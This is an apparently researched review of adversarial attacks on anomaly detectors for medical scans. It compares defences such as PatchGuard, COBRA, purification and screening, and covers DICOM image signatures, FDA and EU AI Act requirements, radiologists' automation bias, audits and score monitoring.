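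A vision transformer divides the image into small patches and learns to score each one. The image's score is the average of its five highest patch scores. Training uses the normal images, the artificial anomalies and attacked copies of both. An extra term in the training loss encourages the model to use information from many other patches when scoring each one, so a few altered patches have less influence.

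Nafez and colleagues tested detectors against 1,000 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255, four times the bound in the ZARND paper. Their medical datasets were Head-CT, which has 200 slices, half of them with haemorrhages, and BraTS2021, which contains MRI scans of brain tumours. The table shows the AUROC for PatchGuard and five other detectors.

| Detector | Head-CT, unaltered | Head-CT, attacked | BraTS2021, unaltered | BraTS2021, attacked |
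|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore (stored features) | 92.4% | 5.1% | 91.6% | 6.3% |
| GLAD (diffusion model) | 93.1% | 14.2% | 92.3% | 12.0% |
| GLASS (artificial anomalies) | 94.7% | 8.7% | 95.7% | 7.2% |
| ZARND | 64.3% | 9.7% | 66.7% | 14.0% |
| RODEO | 85.7% | 61.0% | 89.1% | 64.7% |
| PatchGuard | 97.3% | 90.4% | 94.3% | 81.0% |

Four more detectors without adversarial training, and one with it, scored between 1% and 16%. PatchGuard also located abnormalities well under attack, with pixel-level AUROCs of 89.3% and 94.5%, although healthy pixels dominate that measure.

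Several parts of PatchGuard's design seem necessary. When trained without attacked copies, it scored 97.1% on unaltered BraTS2021 images but only 10.7% under attack. It scored 23.5% under attack when ResNet-50, a convolutional network, replaced the transformer, and 72.0% without the term that spreads attention across patches. Nafez and colleagues also adversarially trained six other detectors, and none scored above about 20% on attacked BraTS2021 images. Two of the six already used artificial anomalies, so combining these with adversarial training does not guarantee that an existing detector will withstand attack.

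Unlike ZARND's features, PatchGuard's defence reduced accuracy on unaltered medical images only slightly, by about 3 percentage points on BraTS2021. However, PatchGuard and RODEO are both classifiers that learn from artificial disease, and neither estimates how probable a healthy scan is. The most successful defences therefore do not use the likelihood, and they lose some of the appeal of a detector that makes no assumptions about what disease looks like. A distorted rectangle may be a good substitute for a haemorrhage or a tumour, but a poor one for mild tissue loss across the whole brain.

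It is also unclear how strong the attack on PatchGuard was. The paper's main text describes an attack on the whole-image score, but an appendix describes one that makes abnormal patches look normal and normal patches look abnormal within the same image. The second attack makes sense against a map of the lesion, but it hides disease poorly. Raising the scores of healthy patches keeps the average of the five highest patch scores high, so the detector still flags the scan.

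Nafez and colleagues write that PatchGuard also withstood an attack that only lowered the scores of abnormal patches, but give no figures. On photographs of capsules, PatchGuard's AUROC was higher under attack (79.6%) than without one (71.8%), so the attack was not always effective. Before relying on the medical results, a hospital would want someone to repeat the tests with an attack that directly lowers the five highest patch scores of diseased scans.

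### Robustness beyond the tested bound

ZARND scored 80.1% on attacked Head-CT images in its own paper and 9.7% in the PatchGuard paper. The larger ε probably explains much of the drop, but it cannot explain all of it, because the AUROC on unaltered images also differs (89.0% versus 64.3%). The two research groups must have set up the detector or the data differently.

COBRA provides a cleaner comparison because Mirzaei and colleagues tested one trained model at many values of ε. The images came from ISIC2018, a collection of skin photographs in which ordinary moles counted as normal and six other conditions as abnormal. They had trained the model for ε = 2/255.

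| ε | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 81.3% |
| 1/255 | 62.8% |
| 2/255 | 56.1% |
| 4/255 | 49.3% |
| 8/255 | 35.5% |

A perturbation of even one grey level lowered the detector's performance by more than 18 percentage points, and at ε = 4/255 the detector was no better than guessing. A claim that a detector is robust therefore means very little without the value of ε.

PatchGuard seems to decline more slowly, from 86.3% on BraTS2021 at 2/255 to 81.0% at 8/255. But Nafez and colleagues retrained the model for each ε, so these figures don't show how it performs when an attack exceeds the bound it was trained for. They also tested the 8/255 model against perturbations limited by Euclidean length, and it still reached 84.7% at the largest limit they tried, 128/255. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, a perturbation of that length changes each value by only a third of a grey level. The 8/255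 bound allows perturbations about 24 times longer, although an attacker limited by Euclidean length can concentrate the change on a few pixels.

A developer should instead keep the model fixed and raise ε until detection fails. The developer can then state the result in clinical terms, for example that the detector still finds 80% of haemorrhages when an attacker changes each voxel by up to 2 HU. Training with a somewhat larger ε than an attacker is expected to use would leave a margin.

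### How far the medical evidence reaches

The medical collections are small. The Head-CT test has at most 100 normal and 100 abnormal slices, so an AUROC of 66.7% has a margin of error of at least 7 percentage points. BraTS2021 has 1,251 cases, but all are tumour patients, so its normal images presumably come from the same people. As with SimpleSliceNet, such a test cannot measure false alarms in healthy people. *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* would be a better starting point for attack tests because its training set is five times larger than those of earlier studies. It also includes some detectors first built to find industrial defects.

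The four papers on RODEO, ZARND, COBRA and PatchGuard share authors from one group at Sharif University of Technology in Iran. That makes their methods easier to compare, but a mistake in the group's attack code could affect all the medical figures. The near-total failure of undefended detectors is the most reliable finding, because a faulty attack would be unlikely to cause it and Cao and colleagues found the same on industrial photographs. The successes of the defences need more independent testing.

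These attacks also require the attacker to know the model. An attack that could only query COBRA for scores lowered its AUROC on ImageNet photographs from 85.2% to 82.0%, while PGD lowered it to 57.0%. Stronger query attacks could narrow the difference.

Whole scans are another gap, because RODEO, ZARND and PatchGuard take two-dimensional images as input, while CT and MRI scanners produce volumes. The head CT volumes that Graham and colleagues scored have 6.4 million voxels, about 128 times the number of pixels in PatchGuard's input. For a likelihood that adds up contributions from every voxel, the earlier Gaussian calculation implies that an attack with the same ε would be about 11 times as strong relative to the natural spread of scores. This increase would not apply in the same way to a detector that scores small regions.

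Defending a detector for volumes would also take a long time. On the industrial photographs, COBRA took 95 hours to train with attacks and 9 hours without. Even thorough tests of three-dimensional detectors might reveal little about likelihoods, because *Toward Training-Free Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection in 3D Medical Images* (2026) reports that most such detectors score by reconstruction.

*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) tested attacks on a supervised network that looks for faint objects in CT scans of a phantom, a test object that stands in for a patient. Attacks that human readers could not see caused the network to misclassify up to 75% of the images. Adversarial training then cut the success rate of a more elaborate attack to 7% for classification, without making the network worse at its task. The network was trained on labelled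 scans with and without the objects. A detector trained only on healthy patients has no such labelled examples, so there is no reason to expect adversarial training to protect a likelihood score in the same way.

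## Checking that a scan has not been altered before it is scored

Adversarial training may help a detector withstand perturbations, but it does not help against an edit that cleanly removes a tumour. Before the detector scores an image, a hospital can also check that the file is the one the scanner produced, look for statistical signs of tampering, or try to remove a perturbation.

| Safeguard | Pixel perturbation | Realistic edit |
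|---|---|---|
| Digital signature made at the scanner | Caught, if made after signing | Caught, if made after signing |
| Encrypted transfer | Prevented during the transfer only | Prevented during the transfer only |
| Statistical screening | Often caught, if the attacker did not plan for the screen | Probably missed if the edit is clean |
| Purification | Partly removed, but not reported | A removed tumour stays removed |

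### How a scanner signs an image

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. The DICOM image format has supported signatures since 2001, according to the 2020 review *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*. DICOM (2025) describes the steps in a proposal to update this part of the standard. The signing software lists the parts of the file to cover and computes a digest, a short code that changes if any of those parts changes. It signs the digest with the secret key and stores the result in the file, along with a certificate that identifies the signer and contains the public key. The receiving program recomputes the digest and checks it against the signature.

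A signature check fails if even one pixel changes by one grey level, so it detects an edit regardless of how small ε is or how natural the edit looks. It would detect CT-GAN's tumour removals as reliably as a perturbation.

DICOM (2024) defines an optional signature for the device that creates the image. The signature must cover the pixels, the equipment details and the study's identifying numbers, among other things. It doesn't have to cover the patient's name, although a manufacturer may include it. If the name isn't signed, someone could put a sick patient's name on a healthy person's scan without invalidating the signature. The hospital would catch the swap only by comparing the signed study number with its own record of the examination.

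Harmless processing can also invalidate a signature. In some compressed formats, for example, software may divide the pixel data into different fragments without changing the picture. Detectors also rescale and crop scans before scoring them, so a developer should verify the original file first. The same program should then preprocess and score those same pixels, so that an attacker has little chance to switch the file in between.

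### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the signed parts of the file have not changed since someone with the key signed them, but not that the image was genuine at that moment. Service or installation engineers typically enter the key as a setting on the device, so malicious software on the scanner could alter an image before it is signed, or copy the key and use it elsewhere.

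The scanner's owner may be the attacker, as when a clinic perturbs its own scans before sending them to an insurer. DICOM (2026) leaves each site to decide how to issue and check certificates, so a dishonest clinic could issue its own certificate and sign altered scans. The insurer would have to require certificates from the manufacturer or another outside party, and scanners whose signing keys the clinic's staff can't extract.

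The signing time needs similar caution because nobody outside the site certifies it. The standard also allows a certified timestamp, for which an outside service signs the signature together with the time. With this timestamp, a drug company could not alter a trial scan years later and pass off the new signature as an old one.

An attacker without a key can delete the signature. *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* points out that this works wherever an archive accepts both signed and unsigned images. DICOM (2022) has a profile under which systems must validate signatures "wherever possible", but an unsigned image has no signature to validate. A hospital would need to keep a list of the scanners that sign images and reject unsigned images from them.

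Watermarks are harder to delete because they embed the check in the pixels as a faint high-frequency pattern. They work poorly with likelihood scores because a watermark is also a small perturbation. Even random noise of one grey level raised the average NLL of every flow that Xia and colleagues tested.

### How far hospitals use signatures and encryption

No current figures seem to exist for the share of hospitals or scanners that sign images, but the share is almost certainly small. Clunie (2024), in *Medical Image Integrity Issues*, describes integrity checks such as signatures as "unusual, unnecessary, expensive" in practice, and says that people usually consider reliable transport and storage sufficient. Clunie edits the DICOM standard, so this is a well-informed view of what hospitals do, though one may disagree that the checks are unnecessary.

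In 2007, *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results* identified the lack of a widespread system for issuing and checking keys as an obstacle to digital signatures. The 2020 review found the same gap and added that very few scanners could sign or encrypt anything. Hospitals didn't ask for signatures because most of their other equipment couldn't use them, so manufacturers didn't offer them. One proposed workaround is to put a small computer next to an old scanner to sign each image and pass it on to the archive. The signature would reveal later changes, but the computer would also sign an image that someone had already altered on the scanner.

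The cryptography is out of date as well. The 2026 standard still allows signers to use MD5 and SHA-1, although researchers can construct different files that have the same digest under either algorithm. This mostly helps an attacker who can prepare an image before the scanner signs it. Zhang, Ge and colleagues add in a March 2026 draft, *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, that most certificate authorities no longer support the certificate format the standard requires. DICOM lists a change that would retire outdated algorithms as a candidate for its November 2026 edition. The larger update that grew out of the draft had not yet gone out for public comment.

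Encrypted transfer is easier to add, because a gateway can encrypt traffic for machines that can't do it themselves. It normally uses TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, which stops outsiders from reading or changing a scan in transit between two computers. It doesn't protect against changes made to a scan in the archive before it is sent. According to DICOM's *Security* page, the standard supports encryption but doesn't require it, and hospitals quite commonly send each other unencrypted images through an encrypted private network. Such a network protects the link between sites but not necessarily the traffic inside each one.

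The most recent figure comes from Huq and Alves, who report that only five of the exposed servers they found (0.14%) used the port reserved for encrypted DICOM. Some of the others may have used encryption on another port. A server that anyone on the internet can reach is also likely to be worse protected than most, so the figure is weak evidence about hospitals in general.

### Screening with a density over features

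Statistical screening requires nothing from the scanner. *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Medical Images* (Li and Zhu, 2020), an early medical use of such screening, applies the Gaussian log-likelihood from the two-pixel example to a classifier's features instead of grey levels. The method relies on the observation that a perturbation too faint to see grows as it passes through the layers of a network. By the last layer, the features of perturbed images lie well away from those of unaltered ones.

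One screen fits a Gaussian to the 1,024 final features that a network trained to recognise 14 findings on chest X-rays produces for unaltered training images. It rejects any X-ray whose log-likelihood under this Gaussian falls below a threshold that 95% of the training images pass. The screen was tested on 1,000 unaltered X-rays from the public NIH ChestX-ray14 collection and on a perturbed copy of each.

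When the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier, the screen detected PGD images with an F1 score of 0.975. (F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) A screen that caught every perturbed image and rejected 5% of the unaltered ones would be expected to get this score. When Li and Zhu calculated the perturbations on a different network, F1 fell to 0.903, which at the same false-alarm rate means the screen caught about 86% of the perturbed images. These perturbations disturb the target network's features less, so an attacker who knows less about the classifier may be harder to catch.

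The screen also rejects some genuine images. Li and Zhu suggest that these come from the tails of the distribution, where the classifier does badly anyway. An X-ray in the tails may show a rare disease. A screen fitted only to healthy scans would be worse, because it would reject diseased scans as well as altered ones.

### Comparing predictions before and after noise

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, October 2026) proposed a screen that needs no extra model. It adds weak random noise to an image and measures how far the classifier's prediction moves. The noise should hardly change the prediction for an unaltered image, but in a perturbed image it disrupts the attacker's pattern and the prediction moves back towards the original answer. The screen repeats this eight times, takes the median change, and flags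 the image if that median exceeds two standard deviations of the changes seen in unaltered images.

They used four attacks to test three networks on children's chest X-rays (pneumonia or healthy), brain MRI (tumour or healthy) and retinal photographs (diseased or healthy). The table gives the average detection rate for each network, followed by the false-alarm rate.

| Network | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI | Retina |
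|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 99.1%, 2.5% | 97.9%, 2.2% | 93.0%, 4.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 96.3%, 3.7% | 98.1%, 1.8% | 93.7%, 4.4% |
| ViT-B16 | 92.2%, 4.0% | 94.1%, 2.2% | 89.0%, 2.3% |

The overall averages are 94.8% detection and 3.0% false alarms. These figures exclude attacks that failed to change the diagnosis, which is reasonable if the aim is to prevent wrong diagnoses. Detection for ResNet50V2 on chest X-rays was 86.1% when failed attacks and all 624 test images were included. It rose to 98.0% when Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska kept only the 429 images on which the classifier was most clearly right. A hospital would also have to screen images like the 195 they left out.

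A more serious limitation is that the iterative attacks stopped as soon as the classifier's prediction changed, which a real attacker has no reason to do. The attacked images were therefore probably only just on the wrong side of the decision boundary, where a little noise can push them back.

The method may also not carry over to likelihood scores. If noise with standard deviation s is added to every pixel of an image x, a Gaussian model's NLL changes on average by

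$$\mathbb{E}[\text{NLL}(x+\eta)]-\text{NLL}(x)=\tfrac12 s^2\,\mathrm{tr}(K^{-1})$$

where η is the noise and tr(K⁻¹) is the sum of the diagonal entries of K⁻¹. The image x does not appear on the right. In the two-pixel detector with independent pixels, noise of 2 grey levels raises the NLL by an average of 0.10 for every image, attacked or not, so the average change reveals nothing. A deep flow might behave differently, but nobody seems to have tried this screen on one.

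### Attackers who know about the screen

Any such screen compares a score with a threshold, so an attacker can try to fool the screen and the detector at once. Li and Zhu's attacks targeted only the classifier. Mirzaei and colleagues directly attacked a very similar score, a Gaussian mixture over ordinary features, and it failed completely.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska report no test against an attacker who knew about the noise, so their results don't support the claim in their conclusion of "the inability to craft an adaptive attack", meaning one designed with the screen in mind. Earlier in the paper they claim only that an attack resistant to noise is difficult to create. Adding noise to each image did not fully protect AdvRAD, the industrial detector, from an attack that allowed for the noise.

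They also concede that the screen would be weaker against patches added to an image, because slight noise doesn't undo them. They argue that people would easily see a patch on a scan. That may be true of a crude patch, but the blocks that CT-GAN replaces deceived radiologists.

A screen can still be useful because it makes an attacker fool both the detector and the screen within the same ε, and it may stop someone using a standard attack who doesn't know the screen exists. But a developer should report the screen's detection rate against an attack aimed at both, since the rate against an attacker unaware of the screen is weak evidence of how it would perform against a determined one.

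### One altered scan in 100,000

Even a good screen will mostly flag genuine scans, because altered ones are presumably very rare. If π is the share of scans that someone has altered, d the screen's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate, the number of genuine scans flagged for each altered one caught is

$$\frac{f\,(1-\pi)}{d\,\pi}$$

Nobody knows π, the proportion of scans that have been altered. If it is one in 100,000, a screen that detects every altered scan and raises false alarms on 1% of genuine scans will flag about 1,000 genuine scans for each altered one it detects. With the October 2026 screen's average detection rate of 94.8% and false alarm rate of 3.0%, that rises to about 3,200 genuine scans.

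For half of the flagged scans to have actually been altered, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000. Showing that a screen achieves this rate would require testing it on about 300,000 unaltered scans without a single false alarm, far more scans than any of these studies used.

Whether 1,000 false flags are too many depends on what the hospital does with them. It could not feasibly investigate each one as possible fraud. But if a flag only means that a radiologist reads the scan without relying on the detector, a 1% false-alarm rate adds at most one reading per 100 scans. That extra work is acceptable in a hospital that otherwise leaves low-scoring scans unread, and the reading protects against perturbations because they leave the lesion visible.

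A flag is more likely to be correct where tampering is more common. If an insurer has reason to think 1% of the images from certain clinics are altered, it can expect about one in four flags from the October 2026 screen to be correct, provided the clinics have not prepared for the screen.

Signature checks also have a base-rate problem. If one scan in 100,000 is altered, and one signed file in 1,000 fails its check because of recompression or an expired certificate, there will be about 100 harmless failures for each altered scan. These failures are easier to resolve because the hospital can often fetch the original from the scanner and compare the two files.

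### Purification and the risk to small lesions

Purification avoids false flags by processing every image. A generative model is meant to remove any perturbation before the detector scores the image. DiffPure, a widely used method, adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, much as Cao and colleagues did for the CFA detector.

*FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) uses a continuous flow instead. One version trains on pairs of attacked and clean images and learns to move each attacked image in a straight line towards its clean original. Another needs no examples of attacks and adds noise, as DiffPure does. The paper tests several purifiers on CIFAR-10 photographs, which pass through the purifier before they are classified, and the table gives the classifier's accuracy. In the last two columns the attacker knows about the purifier, and the final column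 counts an image as correct only if the classifier gets it right ten times in a row.

| Purifier | Unaltered | PGD, attacker unaware | Attacker aware | Aware, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 0.0% | – | – |
| DiffPure | 90.0% | 89.1% | 40.6% | 17.7% |
| Likelihood maximisation | 82.9% | 67.6% | 12.6% | 4.8% |
| FlowPure, trained on PGD | 96.0% | 92.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| FlowPure, with noise | 89.6% | 88.8% | 43.1% | 21.9% |

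The purifier that worked best against attackers who didn't know about it was almost useless against those who did. Collaert and colleagues conclude that none of these methods is practical against someone with full access, and argue that research should concentrate on attackers who don't know about the purifier. Many real attackers may not know, but a clinic that can buy the same software as the insurer could find out about the purifier.

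Likelihood maximisation is a particularly bad way to clean a scan before a likelihood-based detector scores it. It works by making the image more probable, which is also what an attacker hiding a tumour wants to do.

The other methods carry a similar risk in a milder form. Suppose a purifier adds noise with variance s² and then makes the best estimate of the original image under a Gaussian model of healthy scans. On average, this multiplies the image's distance from the mean along each direction by

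$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+s^2}$$

where λ is the variance of healthy scans in that direction. Take the earlier example with variances of 1 and 0.01, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Distances shrink by only 4% in the wide direction but by 80% in the narrow one. A perturbation of length 0.3 in the narrow direction, which used to lower the log-likelihood of the mean image by 4.5, now lowers it by 0.18. But the abnormal image that was 4 standard deviations out in the same direction is now only 0.8 out, and its excess NLL falls from 8 to 0.32. The purifier has removed the disease as thoroughly as the attack.

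FlowPure's first step mixes 85% of the image with 15% noise. On a brain CT window of 80 HU, that would be about 14 HU of noise per pixel, while an early stroke may darken tissue by only 5 HU. Over a patch of 20 × 20 pixels, the darkening is seven times the standard deviation of the averaged noise, so it should survive the noise. Over 3 × 3 pixels, the two are about equal, and a model that has seen only healthy brains will probably fill the patch with healthy tissue.

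Dong and colleagues make the same point about medical images in general. The region that reveals the disease often covers only a few pixels, so preprocessing is more likely to destroy it than to destroy the subject of a photograph. They also found that few medical defences preprocess the image. No published study seems to have measured how many small lesions a purifier erases before an anomaly detector scores the scan. The closest evidence is the loss of accuracy that Cao and colleagues saw when they cleaned unaltered industrial photographs.

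A developer can measure the loss by repeating the validation test for lesion size on purified scans. Scoring both the original and the purified copy, and flagging the scan if either score is abnormal, is also safer. The original can then still trigger a flag when the purifier erases a lesion, and a larger lesion hidden by a perturbation may reappear in the purified copy. This rule raises more false alarms than either score alone, and it doesn't protect against an attacker who wants to cause them. The radiologist should always see the original scan.

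## Approving the detector and supervising it in use

Defences and screens can fail against an attacker who knows about them, so regulators and hospitals have to provide some of the protection. Regulators decide what a maker must prove before selling a detector, and hospitals decide what a wrong score can lead to and how they would notice it. As of December 2026, none of the main American or European regulatory texts specifies which attacks the maker of a likelihood-based detector should run, or at what perturbation size ε.

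### What American law and guidance require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most diagnostic software before it goes on sale. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, covers any "cyber device", a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. A detector on a hospital network would qualify, since FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) counts even a USB port as a way to connect. The maker must submit a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after sale, provide security patches and list the software components. The law has no specific provision for images altered to fool a model.

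The guidance explains how to meet these duties but is not binding. FDA advises makers to assume that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter data on it, including scans, so the device should check that incoming data has not changed in transit. FDA also considers it impossible to estimate the likelihood of a cyberattack from past incidents, so makers should ask how easily someone could exploit a weakness. A maker therefore can't dismiss altered scans just because nobody has documented one in a clinic.

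The recommended tests are less suited to adversarial examples. One of them, fuzz testing, feeds a program malformed or unexpected data to see whether it fails. A perturbed scan is a valid file with ordinary grey levels, so fuzz testing is unlikely to find the problem. Penetration testers, who try to break into the product, could use projected gradient descent. But the guidance never mentions adversarial examples, so a maker could probably complete every recommended test without attacking the anomaly score.

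An FDA reviewer could still ask the maker to test such an attack. The agency compares many new devices with one already on the market, and it may request more performance data if the new device carries additional risks. It also lets a maker pass a remaining risk on to the hospital only after assessing and explaining that risk, which is hard for an attack the maker has never tried.

FDA lists algorithm changes that do not alter the software's structure or connections as unlikely to affect cybersecurity, so the maker can submit a short summary instead of full security documents. That is reasonable for most software, but it could cause problems later with a detector, because retraining can change its robustness while every connection stays the same. PatchGuard's defence, for example, fails almost completely when it is trained without attacked images.

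Makers can also get some updates approved in advance. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the "predetermined change control plan", which lets a maker carry out the updates it covers without a new application for each one. Such a plan might cover new thresholds for new scanners. A careful maker would include attack tests in the checks each update must pass.

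FDA's separate guidance on AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, appeared in January 2025. It covers a device's whole life, from design to use, according to *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025). Its list of threats includes "model evasion", altering inputs to deceive a model, but it specifies no perturbation size ε. The guidance still seems to be a draft. *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) treated it as one in May 2026, and FDA has put the final version on its B-list of documents to publish as resources allow.

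### What the European Union requires, and from when

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, makers must take measures against attacks specific to AI, including poisoned training data and adversarial examples, which the article describes as inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the maker has tested.

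Together these articles come close to requiring attack tests, because a maker could hardly show that a measure works without attacking the detector. But they don't specify an ε, a type of attack or a pass mark. A maker might also cite the words "where appropriate" to argue that a detector needs no defence if a radiologist reads every scan.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left Article 15 unchanged and kept medical devices under the high-risk rules. Only machinery moved to the list of products that mostly follow their own sector's law. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe complained that the industry had wanted a single set of requirements under the existing device rules. The European Commission had proposed moving medical devices to the same list as machinery in a separate package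 in December 2025, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025).

The high-risk duties for medical devices start on 2 August 2028. A detector whose type and model reached the market before then is exempt until its design changes significantly. But if the maker intends it for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, and this may apply to detectors in many public hospitals. A maker could therefore sell an untested detector to private clinics in 2027 and keep selling the same model for years.

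The duties might also be narrowed before they take effect. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where makers can skip parts of Articles 9 to 15 because device law already gives equal protection. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires makers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, but it doesn't mention adversarial examples, so it would be hard to argue that it protects patients as well as Article 15 does. Under the amendment, products that satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on digital products, also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. This should not apply here, because that act excludes medical devices.

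| Text | Status in December 2026 | Must a maker attack the score? | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B (US) | In force | Not explicitly | None |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Final, not binding | No, though a reviewer could ask | None |
| FDA guidance on AI devices | Apparently still a draft | Lists the threat, not binding | None |
| Medical Device Regulation (EU) | In force | Not explicitly | None |
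| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 (EU) | Applies to devices from August 2028 | In effect yes, "where appropriate" | None |

Technical standards could require manufacturers to justify ε in clinical units and publish detection rates at several values. A single legal value would be a mistake, because the same number of grey levels can hide a stroke in one CT window and be trivial in another. The European Union cited the late arrival of standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties, so manufacturers don't yet have one to follow.

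### How a wrong label affects the reader

Both legal systems allow a maker to rely partly on human review. A perturbation leaves the lesion visible, so in principle a radiologist will find it, but a program's wrong answer can lead the radiologist to overlook it.

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions and decide each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The radiologists had no computer results at the first session. At the other three, they saw the output of a sham program, which the researchers had made wrong for 12 patients, with four false normals and eight false alarms.

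| Condition | Wrongly sent no follow-up | Wrongly sent for follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| No program | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Program's result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Program's result deleted afterwards | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, suspicious area outlined | 20.7% | 80.5% |

A false normal result made the radiologists about 12 times as likely to miss a patient who needed a scan. The figure is uncertain because only four X-rays had such a result, but the effect is too large to ignore. The radiologists had recognised nearly all of these cases without help.

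Experience partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI program. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the program, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, all groups chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25%, and very experienced ones 46%.

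Neither experiment used an anomaly detector or an attack, but an attacker's false "normal" would reach the radiologist in the same form. A perturbation too faint to see could cause the radiologist to miss a plainly visible tumour. The German screening data are consistent with this, since radiologists there spent about half as long on examinations that the program had labelled normal.

The AI Act requires makers to help users stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on a system. A stronger safeguard is to hide the score until the radiologist has recorded a first opinion. This doesn't work perfectly for a triage tool, because a scan's place near the back of the queue reveals that the tool gave it a low anomaly score.

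### Second reads, audits and the rule for low scores

A second reader helps most if they haven't seen the detector's label. Suppose each radiologist misses a visible lesion 3% of the time when reading without the label, and 33% of the time after seeing a false "normal". If their errors are independent, two radiologists both miss the lesion in about one case in 1,000 without the label and about one in nine with it. The second rate would probably be higher in practice because the same label misleads them both.

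Reading every low-scoring scan twice takes a lot of time, so a hospital may prefer to re-read a random sample. If it re-reads 5% of them, a single altered scan has a 95% chance of escaping. The odds change when someone attacks repeatedly. The chance that the audit selects at least one of k altered scans is

$$1-(1-a)^k$$

where a is the share that the hospital re-reads. At 5%, that chance passes one half after 14 altered scans and reaches 90% after 45. An audit could therefore expose a clinic that perturbs scans routinely, but it would do little for one targeted patient. The sample also has to be random and secret until after scoring, or the attacker could avoid it.

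An audit is mainly useful for measuring ordinary errors. If reviewers find no missed disease in 1,000 low-scoring scans, the true miss rate among such scans is probably below 0.3%. A smaller audit can easily be falsely reassuring. The British chest X-ray study found one clinically significant miss in every 400 normal labels. At that rate, a sample of 200 would contain no misses about 60% of the time.

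The simplest protection is a rule that no case is closed on a low score alone. A radiologist reads every scan, and a doctor can order another test whatever the score. The hospital then gives up most of the possible saving in labour, which in the Spanish mammography trial was more than half of the reading workload. That may be too much to give up for a program with strong evidence behind it. But no detector trained only on healthy scans has comparable evidence yet, so nobody has shown that the saving would be safe.

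If someone has cleanly removed a tumour from an image, having more people read that image won't help. The reviewer needs other evidence, ideally the scanner's own copy of the file. This check is worth making when a scan scores low but the patient's symptoms strongly suggest disease.

### Monitoring the scores

Approval covers the detector as it was when tested, but scanners, software and patients change. Zadorozhny and colleagues cite evidence that a medical model's performance can fall sharply on data only a couple of years newer than its training data. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA increasingly expects developers to monitor for this kind of drift.

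The basic method is to track the distribution of scores separately for each scanner. If a scanner produces 100 head CT scans a day and their scores have a standard deviation of 1, the daily average has a standard error of 0.1. A software update that lowers every score by 0.5 would then move the average by five standard errors, and the hospital can notice within a day.

Such a shift can look like an improvement. In the earlier example of two bell curves, the detector raised false alarms on 5% of healthy scans and caught 64% of disease. If an update lowers all scores by 0.5, perhaps because the scanner now smooths its images more, false alarms fall to 1.6%, but the detector catches only 44% of disease. Staff who tracked only false alarms would miss this drop in detection.

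After any update to the scanner or the detector, the hospital should reset the threshold using new scans that radiologists have confirmed as healthy. It should also rescore a fixed set of reference scans. Because the files are the same, any change in their scores must come from the detector or its preprocessing. Scores should return to the expected range for each scanner and each patient group. Zadorozhny and colleagues warn that a density model can mistake a legitimate but under-represented group for an anomaly, and an average over all patients could hide this.

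None of this would reveal an attack on one patient. Lowering a single score by 3 changes the daily average by 0.03, less than a third of its standard error.

Logging scores just below the threshold may help catch an attacker who changes each scan no more than necessary. A single such score is weak evidence, because about 1.1% of healthy scans in this example fall within 0.1 below the threshold, so one turns up every day without any attack. Several from the same clinic are more informative. If a clinic sends 200 healthy scans, about two should fall in that range. Twelve would be extremely unlikely by chance and would justify an investigation. An attacker can avoid this pattern by lowering the scores further.

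To investigate one patient's result, the hospital needs to know exactly which file the detector scored, so the log should contain the file's digest along with the score, threshold and software version. Staff can later compare this digest with that of the scanner's copy. The FDA recommends keeping security logs off the device, which also makes it harder for an intruder to rewrite them.

| Check | Drift after an update | Attack on many scans | Attack on one patient |
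|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for each scanner | Yes | Often | No |
| Share of scans flagged | If the shift is large | Often | No |
| Scores just below the threshold, by sender | Sometimes | Only if the attacker stops there | No |
| Reference scans rescored | Only changes to the detector | No | No |
| Digest compared with the scanner's copy | No | Yes | Yes, unless the attacker also changed that copy |
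| Radiologist's finding compared with the score | Yes | Yes | Only if the lesion is still visible |
| Later diagnosis compared with the score | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, but late |

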